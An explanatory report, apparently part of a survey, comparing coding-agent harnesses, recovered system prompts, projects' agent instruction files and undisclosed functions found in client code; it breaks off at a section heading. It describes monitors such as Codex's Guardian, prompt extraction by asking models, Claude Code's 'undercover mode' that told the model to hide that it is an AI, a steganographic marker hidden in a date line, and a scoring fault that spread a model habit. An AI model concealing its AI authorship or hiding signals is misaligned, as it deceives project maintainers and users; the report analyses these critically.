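**The session record.** Throughout the task, the harness writes the messages and tool results to a file on the user's machine, one entry per line. It almost always adds entries without altering earlier ones. Auto-compact adds a marker and a summary, so the older messages remain on disk after they leave the model's context. Each subagent has its own file. The user can later resume the conversation or start a new branch from it. In either case, if the user approved `npm test` only for the original session, Claude Code will ask for approval again.

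### The same task in Codex CLI and Mini-SWE-Agent

Codex would repair the test through much the same cycle, but it relies more on the operating system for safety than Claude Code, whose operating-system sandbox is optional. Barbaste and colleagues found sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows in Codex's source. Even when a command is allowed to write to the project folder, the sandbox keeps some subfolders read-only, including `.git`, which holds the project's version history.

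Codex also checks commands against written rules. A rule can include examples of commands it should and shouldn't match, and Codex tests these examples when it loads the rule. For instance, a rule that allows `git status` can list `git push` as a command it must not match. If a command would need the user's approval, a separate model session named Guardian reviews the planned action first. Codex treats a timeout or an unreadable answer from Guardian as a refusal.

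The two products also edit and delegate differently. Codex's model edits by writing a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add, in a format designed for Codex. When Codex starts a subagent, it can pass on the whole conversation or only the last few turns. It can also start one subagent for each row of a spreadsheet, which suits jobs such as checking a hundred modules for the same fault.

By July 2026, Codex's client was also receiving its main instructions for each model from a catalogue on OpenAI's servers, with a bundled copy as a fallback. OpenAI can therefore change this part of the harness without releasing a new client.

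Mini-SWE-Agent handles the same task with a much simpler design. The model writes a short thought and one command, such as `npm test`. The program runs the command and adds the output to the conversation, and the model writes the next command. To repair the file, the model might use `sed`, a standard program for replacing text. Each command runs in a new shell, so changing folders in one command doesn't affect the next. By default, commands run without anyone's approval, but users can turn on a confirmation step or run the agent in a container.

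This simplicity suits research, because if two models score differently in the same tiny harness, the harness is unlikely to be the reason. Mini-SWE-Agent solved at least 74% of the real software faults in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, compared with 72.7% for Claude Code and 69.1% for Codex. These figures are the makers' own, from spring 2026, and aren't directly comparable. Much of the code in the larger products serves purposes the benchmark doesn't measure, such as protecting the user's files and letting companies control what their staff's agents may do.

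OpenClaw's design reflects a different purpose. It runs continuously and connects an agent to about two dozen messaging services, including WhatsApp and Slack. Liu and colleagues found that its security depends mainly on controlling who can message it, through pairing codes and lists of approved senders. Claude Code focuses instead on what the model may do on a developer's machine. This difference makes sense because a stranger can send a WhatsApp message but normally can't type into a developer's terminal. Still, comparing two products can't separate the effect of purpose from the preferences of their development teams.

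### What the eleven harnesses have in common

All eleven loops are versions of ReAct, a pattern published in 2022 in which a model reasons, acts and observes the result before continuing. Rombaut found that most agents combine several basic patterns, such as making a plan and carrying it out, or writing, testing and repairing code. Barbaste and colleagues accept this more detailed description and find examples among their own eleven. Aider, for instance, checks its edits for errors and sends any problems back to the model, up to three times by default.

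None of the eleven projects uses a general agent framework, a library of ready-made parts for building agents, to run its agent. The best-known such framework is LangChain. The researchers checked every project's list of dependencies, searched about four million lines of code for imports of more than a dozen frameworks, and spent several weeks looking for copied or indirectly loaded versions. The closest cases were Aider, which can install the LlamaIndex framework to search its own help pages, and OpenCode, which uses a library from the company Vercel to communicate with models but not to direct the agent.

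This result is solid for the eleven systems, because readers can check whether a program imports a library. At least one harness outside the eleven, LangChain's Deep Agents, is built with a framework. The reason for the pattern is less certain. The researchers argue that developers can debug their own code more easily, which matters when an agent is changing someone's files. That is plausible, and Anthropic gave similar advice in 2024, but readers can't tell from a list of imports why a team made its choice.

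All eleven agents let the model search a project's code for exact words, match file names and open files as needed. Aider also builds a ranked map of the project's functions and classes. None of the eleven searches the code with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, so that software can find a function for "signing in" when someone searches for "login". OpenClaw uses embeddings by default, but only to search past conversations.

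One practical reason to avoid embeddings here is that code changes constantly, so an index of it soon becomes outdated. Another is that programmers' computers already have fast tools for text search. Barbaste and colleagues also cite a benchmark, CodeRAG-Bench, in which retrieval helped greatly with some programming tasks and hardly at all with others. Their finding does not cover the closed products they left out, such as Cursor.

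The harnesses differ greatly in size. Codex has about 1.1 million lines of code, about 220 times as many as Mini-SWE-Agent's full source of about 5,000 lines and about 11,000 times as many as its 100-line core. Neither ratio quite matches the range the study describes, which is three orders of magnitude, or a factor of about a thousand. Much of the difference has little to do with solving programming tasks. About three-fifths of OpenCode's non-test code belongs to its terminal, web and desktop interfaces and its developer kit, and Codex includes a system for live voice conversations.

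Size doesn't predict how a harness protects the user. In their April edition, the researchers suspected a structural link between size and sandboxing because the two largest systems, Codex and Gemini CLI, were also the only two with sandboxes for all three major operating systems. In July they added Hermes, with about 642,000 lines, and OpenCode, with about 578,000, and neither has a sandbox of its own. Hermes scans the text the agent reads for malicious instructions, and OpenCode analyses the structure of each command before applying its permission rules.

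Seven of the eleven agents ask a model to summarise the conversation when it approaches the limit, and nine can run subagents. This agreement is also weaker evidence that the designs work well than it would be if the teams had reached them independently, because the teams read each other's code. Comments in Hermes credit OpenCode for its method of matching edits and Codex for its method of approving commands, and OpenCode's comments credit Gemini CLI and another agent, Cline. Some of the agreement is therefore copying, which shows only that one team thought another's idea worth using.

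To find out which parts of an agent improve results, researchers have to change them and run the agent. In an experiment cited by Barbaste and colleagues, Lin and colleagues let software improve a harness that began with only a command line, then measured the contribution of individual components. Long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points to the success rate, tools added 3.3, and middleware (code that runs between the model and its actions) added 2.2. The revised system prompt on its own lowered the rate by 2.3 points, though someone reading the finished harness might easily have guessed that this carefully written prompt helped the most.

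### The claim that 1.6% of Claude Code is AI

A widely repeated figure from this research is that only 1.6% of Claude Code's source is "AI decision logic" and the other 98.4% is infrastructure. Liu and colleagues include the figure in their paper but didn't calculate it. They attribute it to "community analysis of the extracted source", without naming an author, linking to the analysis or explaining the method. They grade community analysis as the weakest tier of evidence.

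As the number spread, bloggers began to drop the caveat that it was an estimate. In *98% of Claude Code Is Not AI*, cobusgreyling still calls it "one community estimate" in the text, though not in the title. In *Claude Code*, finisky presents it as the paper's sharpest number and omits the word "estimate". In *Claude Code Is 1.6% Intelligence and 98.4% Plumbing*, goelh states the 98.4% as a plain fact about the code. The paper contributed to this. It introduces the number as an estimate, but later cites it to support its account of Anthropic's design philosophy and adds that the ratio "is not accidental".

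It isn't clear what the original analyst counted to get 1.6%. If the unit was lines, 1.6% of about 512,000 is roughly 8,200. But `query.ts`, the file that contains the main loop, is 68 kilobytes, which is roughly 1,700 lines at about 40 characters per line, or 0.3% of the total. So the analyst either counted much more than the loop or used a different unit.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as AI. In `auto` mode, a model helps judge whether a command is safe. A model also selects saved notes and writes the summary when a conversation grows too long. The analyst could have classed the code for these functions as AI, because it calls a model, or as infrastructure, because it handles permissions, memory and context. The system prompt and tool descriptions are also hard to class, because they contain no program logic but influence almost everything the model does.

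The phrase "AI decision logic" has a more basic problem. When Claude Code opens one file instead of another, the model makes that choice on Anthropic's servers. In one sense, then, almost none of the client is AI, and the same would be true of an agent with a much larger loop.

The 1.6% figure can still illustrate that the code that calls the model and handles its replies is a small part of a large program, though the structure that Liu and colleagues describe and Mini-SWE-Agent's 100-line core are better evidence of this. The figure does not measure how much of Claude Code's ability comes from the model, because lines of code don't measure ability. It also doesn't show that the other 98.4% is necessary, since that part presumably includes the terminal display and most of the roughly 86 groups of slash commands. It can't show that Claude Code is unusual unless someone applies the same method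 to other agents.

### From code to the designers' values

Liu and colleagues also identify five values that Anthropic's designers care about: human authority over decisions, safety and privacy, reliable execution, greater capability for the user, and adaptation to the user's circumstances. They link these values to thirteen design principles, and the principles to particular parts of the code. For example, the rule that a denial overrides an approval serves human authority and safety.

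The paper took the values from Anthropic's documents and its staff's public statements, then looked for them in the code. This method can show that the program is consistent with what the company says, but it is a weaker test of whether the values shaped the program. Values as broad as "safety" and "capability" would fit many designs, including some that are the opposite of Claude Code's. For example, Claude Code doesn't restore a user's approvals after a break, and the paper cites this as a commitment to safety. If it did restore them, someone could cite that as adaptation to the user.

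Other motives can explain the same code. Liu and colleagues say that isolating subagents serves reliability, safety and capability. Barbaste and colleagues emphasise cost when they describe how some subagents reuse the main agent's exact prompt so that Anthropic's servers don't have to process it again. Both explanations could be right, since designers often have several reasons for a choice and the finished code rarely shows how much each one mattered.

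The code occasionally records the reason for a design choice. A comment beside the summarising function describes a January 2026 experiment on whether to reuse text that the server had already processed. Without reuse, 98% of requests missed the stored text, and these misses accounted for about 0.76% of the work of storing such text across all of Anthropic's users. The comment is good evidence that someone at Anthropic considered cost when designing that feature, but it concerns one setting and can't establish the company's general priorities.

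Published explanations can supply other reasons. Anthropic reported that users approved about 93% of permission requests, and it described the `auto` mode as a response to people approving requests without much thought. The source code shows how the company built the mode, and the two sources together make a stronger case than either would alone.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that source code cannot confirm what its designers intended. As a sixth concern, they also looked for mechanisms that preserve users' skills over time, and found few. They don't list this concern among Anthropic's values because it isn't prominent in the company's stated design values or in the architecture. A harder test of the five values would look for cases where a stated value conflicts with cost or convenience, and check which one prevailed in the code. The lack of restored approvals may be such a case, because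 it makes the product less convenient. But the approvals exist only in memory, and restoring them would have required extra code, so the designers may have chosen caution or may never have built the feature.

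## Instructions and settings as evidence of intended behaviour

Finished code rarely records why its developers built it that way. Written instructions are more direct evidence of intent, because developers use them to tell the model in ordinary language how to act. By August 2025, for instance, Anthropic had added a rule to Claude Code's system prompt against using emojis unless the user asks for them. Anyone who recovers the prompt can be certain of the rule's wording, but the reason for it is harder to establish because the prompt doesn't give one. Only the model's output shows whether the rule works, and Zechner (2025), in *cchistory*, welcomed the rule but added that it didn't always work.

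The wording, the reason and the effect therefore need separate evidence. People who discuss recovered prompts often have good evidence only for the wording.

### Early finds and version tracking

In August 2024, a Reddit user found prompts for Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, in a test release of macOS 15.1. The features summarised text and suggested replies, so they were not agents, but the prompts were in readable files on the user's disk. In a prompt for email replies, Apple instructed the model, "Do not hallucinate." In another, for stories made from a user's photos, it ruled out religious, political, violent and sad subjects. These lines are good evidence of what Apple's staff worried about, but poor evidence that the model stopped inventing facts, because a model often can't detect when it has done so. Apple could also have changed the prompts between the test release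 and the final one.

One set of files shows the wording at only one date, so Zechner built a tool that compares Claude Code's instructions across versions. Because Claude Code assembles some of its prompts only while it runs, the tool downloads each old version from npm, runs it with the message "hello", and records the request the program sends to Anthropic. The request contains the system prompt, the tool definitions and anything the program adds to the user's message.

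Old versions of Claude Code show a warning and quit at startup when they detect a newer release. The extraction tool searches the minified code for the warning's text and removes the function that contains it. It then saves each version's instructions to a file, so readers can compare any two versions line by line. A website built on the tool checked for new releases every 30 minutes.

Between versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.67, the comparison showed dozens of edits. For a few of them, Zechner also suggested a reason or reported a change in the model's behaviour:

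| Change in the instructions | Suggested reason | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic removed a request to clean up files created for testing | The model had deleted files it should have kept | None |
| It removed a request to explain complicated shell commands | Possibly to reduce the load on its servers | None |
| It replaced a long rule about malicious code with a shorter one that allows defensive security work | None | The model stopped refusing to edit harmless low-level code |
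| It told the model always to search with the built-in tool and never to run `grep` as a command | None | Searches improved greatly, but Zechner had also repaired a faulty `grep` shortcut |
| It stopped adding a list of the project's files to the system prompt | To save space in the context | None |

The changes in wording are solid evidence, since they come from requests that the program sent. The suggested reasons are guesses, and Zechner presents them that way. A deleted instruction is especially hard to interpret. Anthropic may have stopped wanting its model to explain shell commands, or the model may have begun to explain them without being told. The reported effects are weak evidence too. In the `grep` example, two things changed at about the same time.

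Each of these traffic recordings covers only one session, and a feature flag or a different set of tools could have changed the prompt.

Some prompts do include the reason for an instruction, so a reader doesn't have to guess it. In Zechner's recordings, Claude Code asks Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, to check shell commands for a second command hidden inside the first. Anthropic warns in the instructions that a user may approve one kind of command and the agent may then send a malicious one that begins the same way.

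### The instruction about goblins

In April 2026, readers of the code that OpenAI publishes for Codex found a strange rule in the base instructions for the GPT-5.5 model. As quoted by Willison (2026), the rule was to "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* rightly inferred that OpenAI was correcting a habit of the model's, but readers could not have learned from the file where the habit came from.

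OpenAI published an explanation, *Where the goblins came from*, on 29 April 2026. The company reported that ChatGPT's answers mentioned goblins 175% more often after it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. After the release of GPT-5.4, staff traced many of these mentions to "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

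The Nerdy system prompt called for playful language, which explained part of the pattern. The larger cause was training, in which software scores a model's outputs and the model learns to produce more of what scores well. OpenAI created one of these scores to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins tended to score higher than answers to the same problem that didn't.

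OpenAI applied the score only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit also spread to responses without it. The company thinks some outputs that mentioned creatures were then used to train later models, which strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which explains the odd list in the rule. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

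OpenAI retired Nerdy in March and removed the score, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The line in Codex was a stopgap for that one model. For users who like goblins, OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the line.

Outsiders can't check this account directly, because only OpenAI has the training data and the scores. Still, it is specific, and it fits the later observation that goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI withdrew the personality. The post doesn't report how well the line in Codex worked.

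The rule was a fix for a training fault and did not reflect a lasting OpenAI policy, but a reader with only the file might have taken it for a house style or a joke. Other oddly specific rules in recovered prompts may also be fixes. The open-source agent Hermes offers direct evidence of this. Barbaste and colleagues found that its developers send some instructions only to certain families of models and describe the failures that prompted them in code comments.

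### Rules that left the prompt

A repair can become unnecessary when the model improves, and vendors also change their minds about how much freedom an agent should have. Barbaste and colleagues tracked one rule about when an agent may commit, which means saving a set of changes to a project's version history. In their April 2026 edition, they reported that every prompt mentioning the version-control program git forbade the agent to commit unless asked.

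By July the agents differed:

- OpenCode and Hermes still had the rule, and so did the instructions Codex used with the older GPT-5.2.
- Mistral Vibe had dropped it. Its prompt now explained how to commit and required a line crediting the agent as co-author.
- In Codex's instructions for GPT-5.6, the word "commit" no longer appeared.

The researchers also list Claude Code among the agents that kept the rule, but they read its source as of March, so that entry doesn't show whether it still had the rule in July. The agents also differed more in April than the researchers first reported. They note elsewhere that OpenHands had never had such a rule and had been instructing its model to commit since before the study's first edition.

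Barbaste and colleagues describe the broader trend as policy moving from prompt text into settings. This would matter to users because the harness can enforce a setting but not a sentence in a prompt. Codex did gain settings of this kind over the period. A company can now use them to impose limits that its staff's own settings can't override.

However, the commit rule is a poor example of the trend. One passage of the study reports that a feature flag named `codex_git_commit` had taken over from the rule in Codex. A later, more detailed passage corrects this by explaining that the flag had briefly controlled how Codex credited itself in commits, and that by July the program no longer used it. The rule was removed from the prompt without a replacement. In Mistral Vibe, one prompt instruction replaced another. So the evidence for rules disappearing or reversing, and for more powerful settings,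 is good, but the evidence that the settings replaced the rules is much weaker.

The researchers suggest that vendors removed rules because newer models had learned to follow them without being told. This is plausible but untested, and other reasons could also explain the removals. Users may have wanted agents to commit more freely. Mistral's list of changes records only that it had "loosened" the constraint. Vendors also have a reason to shorten instructions, since they take up context. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit their own prompts and AGENTS.md files for that reason. None of the eleven prompts allowed an agent to send commits to a shared server, or to rewrite a project's history, on its own initiative.

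Text can also describe a safeguard that doesn't exist. According to OpenCode's description of its editing tool, an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first. Barbaste and colleagues looked for code that enforces this and found none. The warning may still make the model more careful, but someone who read only the tool descriptions would wrongly conclude that OpenCode enforces the rule.

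### Undercover mode

A reader also has to know which users' versions included a recovered instruction before treating it as evidence of what a vendor wants from its product. The Claude Code source that leaked in March 2026 contains instructions used only in versions for Anthropic's own staff. Barbaste and colleagues found that, as an experiment, staff versions limited the model to fewer than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words at the end of a turn, while customers' versions had only general advice to be brief. Staff versions were also the first to include a rule against claiming that failed tests had passed.

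The most disputed of these staff instructions belong to a function called undercover mode, which applied when Anthropic's employees used Claude Code on public projects. *Anthropic epic fail*, by jamesheal, reproduces the prompt, which tells the model that it is "operating UNDERCOVER in a PUBLIC/OPEN-SOURCE repository" and adds: "Do not blow your cover." The prompt covers commit messages and the descriptions of pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change into a project. The model must leave out internal codenames such as Capybara, the name "Claude Code", "any mention that you are an AI" and any line that credits it as co-author. It should write commit messages "as a human developer would".

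The program also enforced part of this itself. According to *Claude Code's Undercover Mode* by finisky, the program removed the co-author line from commits and the "Generated with Claude Code" footer from pull requests. It also left the model's name and the product description out of the system prompt, so that the model had less to reveal. The ban on codenames still depended on the model following its instructions, because the model writes the message.

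The mode was on unless the program could confirm that the project was one of roughly twenty to thirty private Anthropic repositories on a fixed list. The program treated new folders with no online address as public, along with any project it hadn't finished checking. Employees could force the mode on but not off.

Customers never had the mode, because the build tool removed it from the public version along with other staff-only code. In customers' copies, Claude Code normally adds a co-author line that names the model.

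The innocent reading is that the mode protected company secrets. *Claude Code source code leaked* (akitaonrails, 2026) describes it as a way to stop the AI from accidentally revealing internal information. The design supports this reading, since turning the mode on by mistake removed a commit's credit line, while turning it off by mistake could put an unreleased model's name into a public history that nobody could fully erase it from. According to a comment in the code, the mode has no off switch because it protects model codenames.

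Critics replied that the text went further than secrecy required. Some Hacker News commenters thought the mode hid only internal information, and a user named mzajc corrected them by quoting its ban on mentioning AI. In another discussion on the site, a commenter quoted the worry that open-source projects would receive AI-written changes from Anthropic with no sign of their origin. The reply there was that the mode applied only to Anthropic's employees. This is true and should reassure customers, but it doesn't address the worry about the people who receive the employees' changes.

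The wording supports the critics on this point. "Claude Code" is a public product name, and so is "Claude Opus 4.6", which appears in the prompt's examples of what never to write, so hiding them protects no codename. Secrecy didn't require dropping the credit line either, since finisky reports that the code for that line already substituted a public name when it didn't recognise a model. Anthropic may have chosen a blanket ban because it was simpler and left less room for error. Whatever the main purpose was, Anthropic instructed its model to conceal AI authorship from the projects its staff contributed to.

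The source doesn't show how many public changes employees made in this mode, or how often the model followed the instructions. finisky believes the prompt's examples of forbidden messages "almost certainly" came from real incidents, but a programmer could equally have made them up.

### What projects tell their agents

Projects' instruction files differ on whether an agent should reveal its part in the work. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, looked for AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files in 22,854 popular GitHub repositories. Among projects with rules on commit messages, 7.5% prohibited crediting an AI, and only 59 projects required it. But among projects with rules on pull requests, more required disclosure of AI use (5.8%) than prohibited it (1.9%).

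These files record the wishes of the people who deploy an agent, where the system prompt records the vendor's. Researchers have sampled them in several ways:

- Santos, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents*, began with 4,724 repositories that contained a CLAUDE.md file in late August 2025. They kept the 100 most popular that were real applications in English, and collected 328 files from them.
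- Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, gathered 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories: 922 for Claude Code, 694 for Codex and 687 for GitHub Copilot.
- Zarzycki took every repository that GitHub's search returned in thirteen programming languages with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and recent activity, whether or not it used agents.

Only the last approach can show how common the files are. In October 2026, 26.3% of those repositories had at least one of the two files, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. The share also varied by language, from 13.0% of projects in C to 40.8% in TypeScript. Earlier estimates ranged from 5% to 21.7%, but they covered different populations and used different definitions, so the difference doesn't measure growth.

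Santos and colleagues classified the files by their section headings and found software architecture in 72.6% of them, general development guidelines in 44.8% and testing in 35.4%. They conclude that developers put particular weight on the architecture an agent should follow. But a heading such as "Repository Structure" may only introduce a description. Zarzycki's analysis, which separates descriptions from rules, suggests that many such sections are descriptive. It found that 86.2% of projects included knowledge about the project, but only 54.3% had a rule on that subject.

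To make that distinction, Zarzycki used a Claude model to divide the files into 341,852 statements and a stronger Claude model to classify those from a sample of 992 repositories. On average, 52.6% of a project's statements were rules, 29.8% were descriptions and the rest were references, such as commands. The most common rules covered code conventions, building the software and how the agent should work. About half of the projects had rules telling the agent to verify its work before declaring it finished, and about half had rules on writing tests.

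The figures on subjects are less reliable than those on rules. Zarzycki also classified 60 statements by hand before seeing the models' answers. The models matched the hand classifications 82 to 83% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description, but only 43 to 50% of the time on its subject. The models agreed with each other much more closely than with Zarzycki, so agreement between models does not guarantee that a person would read the text the same way.

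Zarzycki found no reason attached to 74.0% of the directives in these files, and only 10.8% of the projects cited an incident or other evidence for any of them. When a project forbids an agent to edit a certain folder without a stated reason, its developers may have lost data there once, or they may have copied the rule from elsewhere.

It can even be unclear whose wishes a sentence expresses. In 11.5% of the projects, the file contained the opening line that Claude Code writes when a user asks it to draft a CLAUDE.md. In 44 projects, the web framework Next.js had inserted a warning that its functions might differ from what the model learned in training. About a third of the projects had instructions that came at least partly from someone or something other than their developers, counting all such traces and files added in commits marked as AI-assisted. Most projects (81.8%) edited their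 files after creating them, but agents made some of those edits, so an edit doesn't prove that a person reviewed the text.

### Plugin catalogues

Developers also share agent settings as plugins. A Claude Code plugin can combine several kinds of component, including skills, which are written instructions that the model loads when they seem relevant, and hooks, which can, for example, run a style check after every edit. A plugin's author can therefore use a skill to ask the model to do something, or a hook to make something happen regardless of what the model does. In *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins*, Hereiz, Lyu and colleagues (2026) collected 8,351 plugins from 2,018 catalogues, which Claude Code calls marketplaces, in 1,926 GitHub repositories.

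Of the plugins, 61.3% were for software engineering, and 34.4% combined more than one kind of component. The number of commits that changed plugins grew 8.8-fold in the six months after the system launched in October 2025. Claude was named as co-author of 34.9% of all the commits, so in plugins, too, a model may have written some of what looks like a developer's stated intention.

The study also shows how instructions can become inaccurate. A skill often comes with a script, and authors changed the script and the instructions together more often than chance would predict. In 78% of these joint changes, the two depended on each other, for instance because a renamed option had to appear in both. If an author updates only the script, the instructions will still describe how the skill used to work.

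### What public repositories leave out

All these samples come from public GitHub projects, and two of the three samples of instruction files consist of popular ones. The samples exclude companies' private code, and a bank or a hospital might have much stricter rules about data than an open-source library needs. Rules about pull requests from strangers are probably more common in public projects.

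The CLAUDE.md file in a public repository may be only part of what the agent receives, because the organisation's and individual user's CLAUDE.md files aren't normally public. Zarzycki examined only files in a project's main folder and so missed any in its subfolders. A repository also doesn't show whether anyone runs an agent on the project, which permission settings they choose or what they type. For example, a developer whose CLAUDE.md requires tests for every change can still tell the agent to skip them.

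These studies also measure what people wrote, not what agents did with it. McMillan (2026) makes this point about *Agent READMEs* and an earlier study of 253 CLAUDE.md files in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*. A rule that appears in half of all projects may therefore still be ineffective.

### Text from files and text from asking

When no file is available, people often ask the model for its instructions. The model's answer and the file have seldom both been available to compare. In one case where they were, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, compared an answer from Claude Code's Explore subagent with the prompt recovered from the npm package. The two texts scored 0.94 for similarity of meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical, but their wording differed.

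That is close enough to learn that the Explore subagent is not allowed to edit files, but not for the version tracking Zechner does, because every difference in the model's phrasing would look like an edit by the vendor. The result also covers only one prompt, in a product that readily disclosed its main instructions. A model told to keep its prompt secret might answer less faithfully.

Without a file to compare, people check whether the model gives the same text each time. In *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, Willison reports that he got the same text several times for ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025 and concluded that it was probably genuine. This is reasonable, since invented instructions would probably vary between answers. But consistent text can still belong to a different product. When a user appeared to get part of the prompt for Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version of Grok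 at the time, Willison noted that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search.

Asking a model can also reveal text that the vendor adds on its servers. In August 2025, Willison sent GPT-5 a two-word request for the current date through OpenAI's API. The model gave the right date, which Willison's program had not supplied, so OpenAI must have added it somewhere. Another user obtained what looked like the full hidden text, including a setting for how wordy the answers should be. Willison thought the text was probably accurate but couldn't confirm it.

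A model's answers can also reveal something that a reader of the files missed. Barbaste and colleagues report that none of their eleven prompts tells the model to refuse harmful requests. But Zheng and colleagues obtained a passage from Claude Code, then running Opus 4.5, that permits authorised security testing and rejects destructive techniques and attacks meant to overload a service. Zechner recorded a similar instruction, to refuse to create or improve malicious code, in a request that Claude Code sent in 2025. Anthropic may have deleted the passage before the March 2026 version that Barbaste and colleagues read, or they may have overlooked it or put it in a different category. Searching the March source would show whether the passage was still there.

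## Undisclosed functions found in client code

An undisclosed function is behaviour in the client that matters to the user but appears in neither the vendor's documentation nor its release notes. People who read client code often find things they didn't expect, but many of these don't meet this definition.

Code counts as present only if it can run in the copy users have. The Claude Code source that leaked in March 2026 included Kairos, an agent meant to run constantly in the background and tidy its own stored memories. According to *Inside Claude Code*, Kairos was switched off in the published build, so it was an unreleased feature. Leftover code doesn't count either. In the published code of Grok Build, Willison found remnants of the function that used to upload users' files to Google Cloud, but they seemed to be disabled.

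A bug differs from an undisclosed function because nobody intended it. If Claude Code wrote dates with slashes because it misread a computer's regional settings, that would be a bug. Telemetry is usage data that a program sends to its maker, and users can normally find out about it. Schmalbach (2026) writes in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* that ordinary telemetry has a name, a defined format and some written policy. Some cases are hard to classify. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* describes code that appears to scan prompts for signs of frustration. If Claude Code reports the results to Anthropic, whether this is ordinary telemetry depends on what the company tells users.

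Malicious code is meant to harm users or to give someone access that users haven't agreed to. A vendor's silence about a function doesn't prove that the function is malicious. A vendor can also disclose a function that users can't see. According to United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*, Anthropic adds an imperceptible watermark to text that Claude generates, but it announced this and describes it in its Help Center.

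People can dispute whether a function is undocumented, because a privacy policy may use a phrase like "technical information" that is broad enough to cover almost anything. Under the definition used here, such wording doesn't disclose a particular function.

### The marked date line

Claude Code adds a short sentence to the prompt to tell the model the current date. In late June 2026, developers reported that the program sometimes changed this sentence's punctuation to carry hidden information. *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (The Decoder, 2026) credits a Reddit user, LegitMichel777, with first exposing the function. On 30 June, a web developer known as Thereallo published a detailed analysis, *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026). Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

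The function depended on a setting named `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, which makes Claude Code send its requests to a different server from Anthropic's own. Companies use the setting to route their staff's requests through an internal gateway, and customers of unofficial resellers use it to reach the reseller. If the setting was empty or contained Anthropic's official address, Claude Code wrote the date normally. Otherwise it made three checks:

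1. It compared the server's hostname with a built-in list of 147 domains. Most belonged to Chinese companies, AI labs or services that appeared to resell access to Claude.
2. It searched the hostname for any of 11 keywords associated with Chinese AI companies.
3. It checked whether the computer's time zone was set to Shanghai or Urumqi, both in mainland China.

The first two checks determined which of four similar characters appeared as the apostrophe in "Today's":

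| Hostname on the domain list? | Keyword in the hostname? | Character used |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | ' (ordinary apostrophe) |
| Yes | No | ’ (right single quotation mark) |
| No | Yes | ʼ (modifier letter apostrophe) |
| Yes | Yes | ʹ (modifier letter prime) |

The third check determined the date format. A Chinese time zone produced slashes, and any other produced hyphens. If all three checks were positive, the sentence changed as follows:

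```
Before:  Today's date is 2026-06-30.
After:   Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30.
```

Four apostrophes and two date formats give eight versions of the sentence, so the marker could carry three bits, or three yes-or-no answers. It could not carry the hostname, the user's name or anything from the user's files. Claude Code could repeat the marker in every request, but this added no information unless the user's settings changed. One of the eight versions was the normal sentence, so an unmarked request didn't reveal whether the user had a custom server.

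The program stored the domains and keywords in scrambled form. It combined each character's code with the number 91, using an operation called XOR, and then wrote the result in base64, a common way of representing data as text. The word "test" would become `Lz4oLw==`. A search of the program for a Chinese company's name would have found nothing, but anyone who reached the function could undo the scrambling because the key was beside it. The scrambling also makes an accident very unlikely, because although a programmer might introduce an odd apostrophe by mistake, this program chose its apostrophe using an encoded list of domains.

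### Which users it affected

Schmalbach found that the function didn't look up the user's internet address or check for a VPN (a service that hides where a connection comes from). Headlines that called it a tracker for Chinese users were therefore only roughly right. It would have marked the sentence sent by a developer in Berlin who used a reseller on the list, but not the one sent by a developer in Shanghai who used a VPN to reach Anthropic's official address.

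The checks could also flag people who had nothing to do with resale. If an engineer in the Shanghai office of a foreign company connected through that company's own gateway, the date would contain slashes even if the gateway's name matched nothing on either list. A university group anywhere could trigger the keyword check by naming a server after the Chinese model it hosted.

Thereallo thought the function stayed inactive for most users, because most people never change the server address. No outsider knows how many users sent marked requests.

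### How developers checked the finding

Thereallo examined an installed copy of version 2.1.196 that carried Anthropic's digital signature, dated 29 June 2026, which is strong evidence that the function came from Anthropic. The post gives the file's hash, a number calculated from its contents, so that others can confirm they have the same file. Thereallo based the finding on reading the function, which the post prints in tidied form, and did not capture a marked request. Thereallo's own computer used the official address, so it would have produced the normal sentence.

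Schmalbach checked the claim independently by comparing versions. Claude Code 2.1.90 inserted the date directly, while 2.1.91 called a new function that could alter the sentence. The same logic was still present in 2.1.196. The function was named `Vla` in Thereallo's copy of 2.1.196 and `Ola` in Schmalbach's, a normal difference in minified code. Schmalbach then reproduced the function and tested five combinations of server and time zone. The two with official connections produced the normal sentence, and the other three produced the expected markers. *Did Anthropic secretly monitor Chinese Claude Code users?* (2026) describes another developer's GitHub report, which covered versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196 and reached the same conclusion.

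These checks leave little doubt that the client could write the marker, but how often the marker reached Anthropic is less clear. Schmalbach captured no live traffic and noted that whether the marker arrived depended on the server in between. A reseller that forwarded the whole prompt would have forwarded the marker too. But some custom servers run other companies' models, and a request sent to one of those might never have reached Anthropic.

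Malwarebytes' *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026) advises worried developers to capture complete requests in a test environment and look for unusual characters. This would have revealed the marker only on a computer whose settings triggered it.

### Anthropic's explanation and the removal

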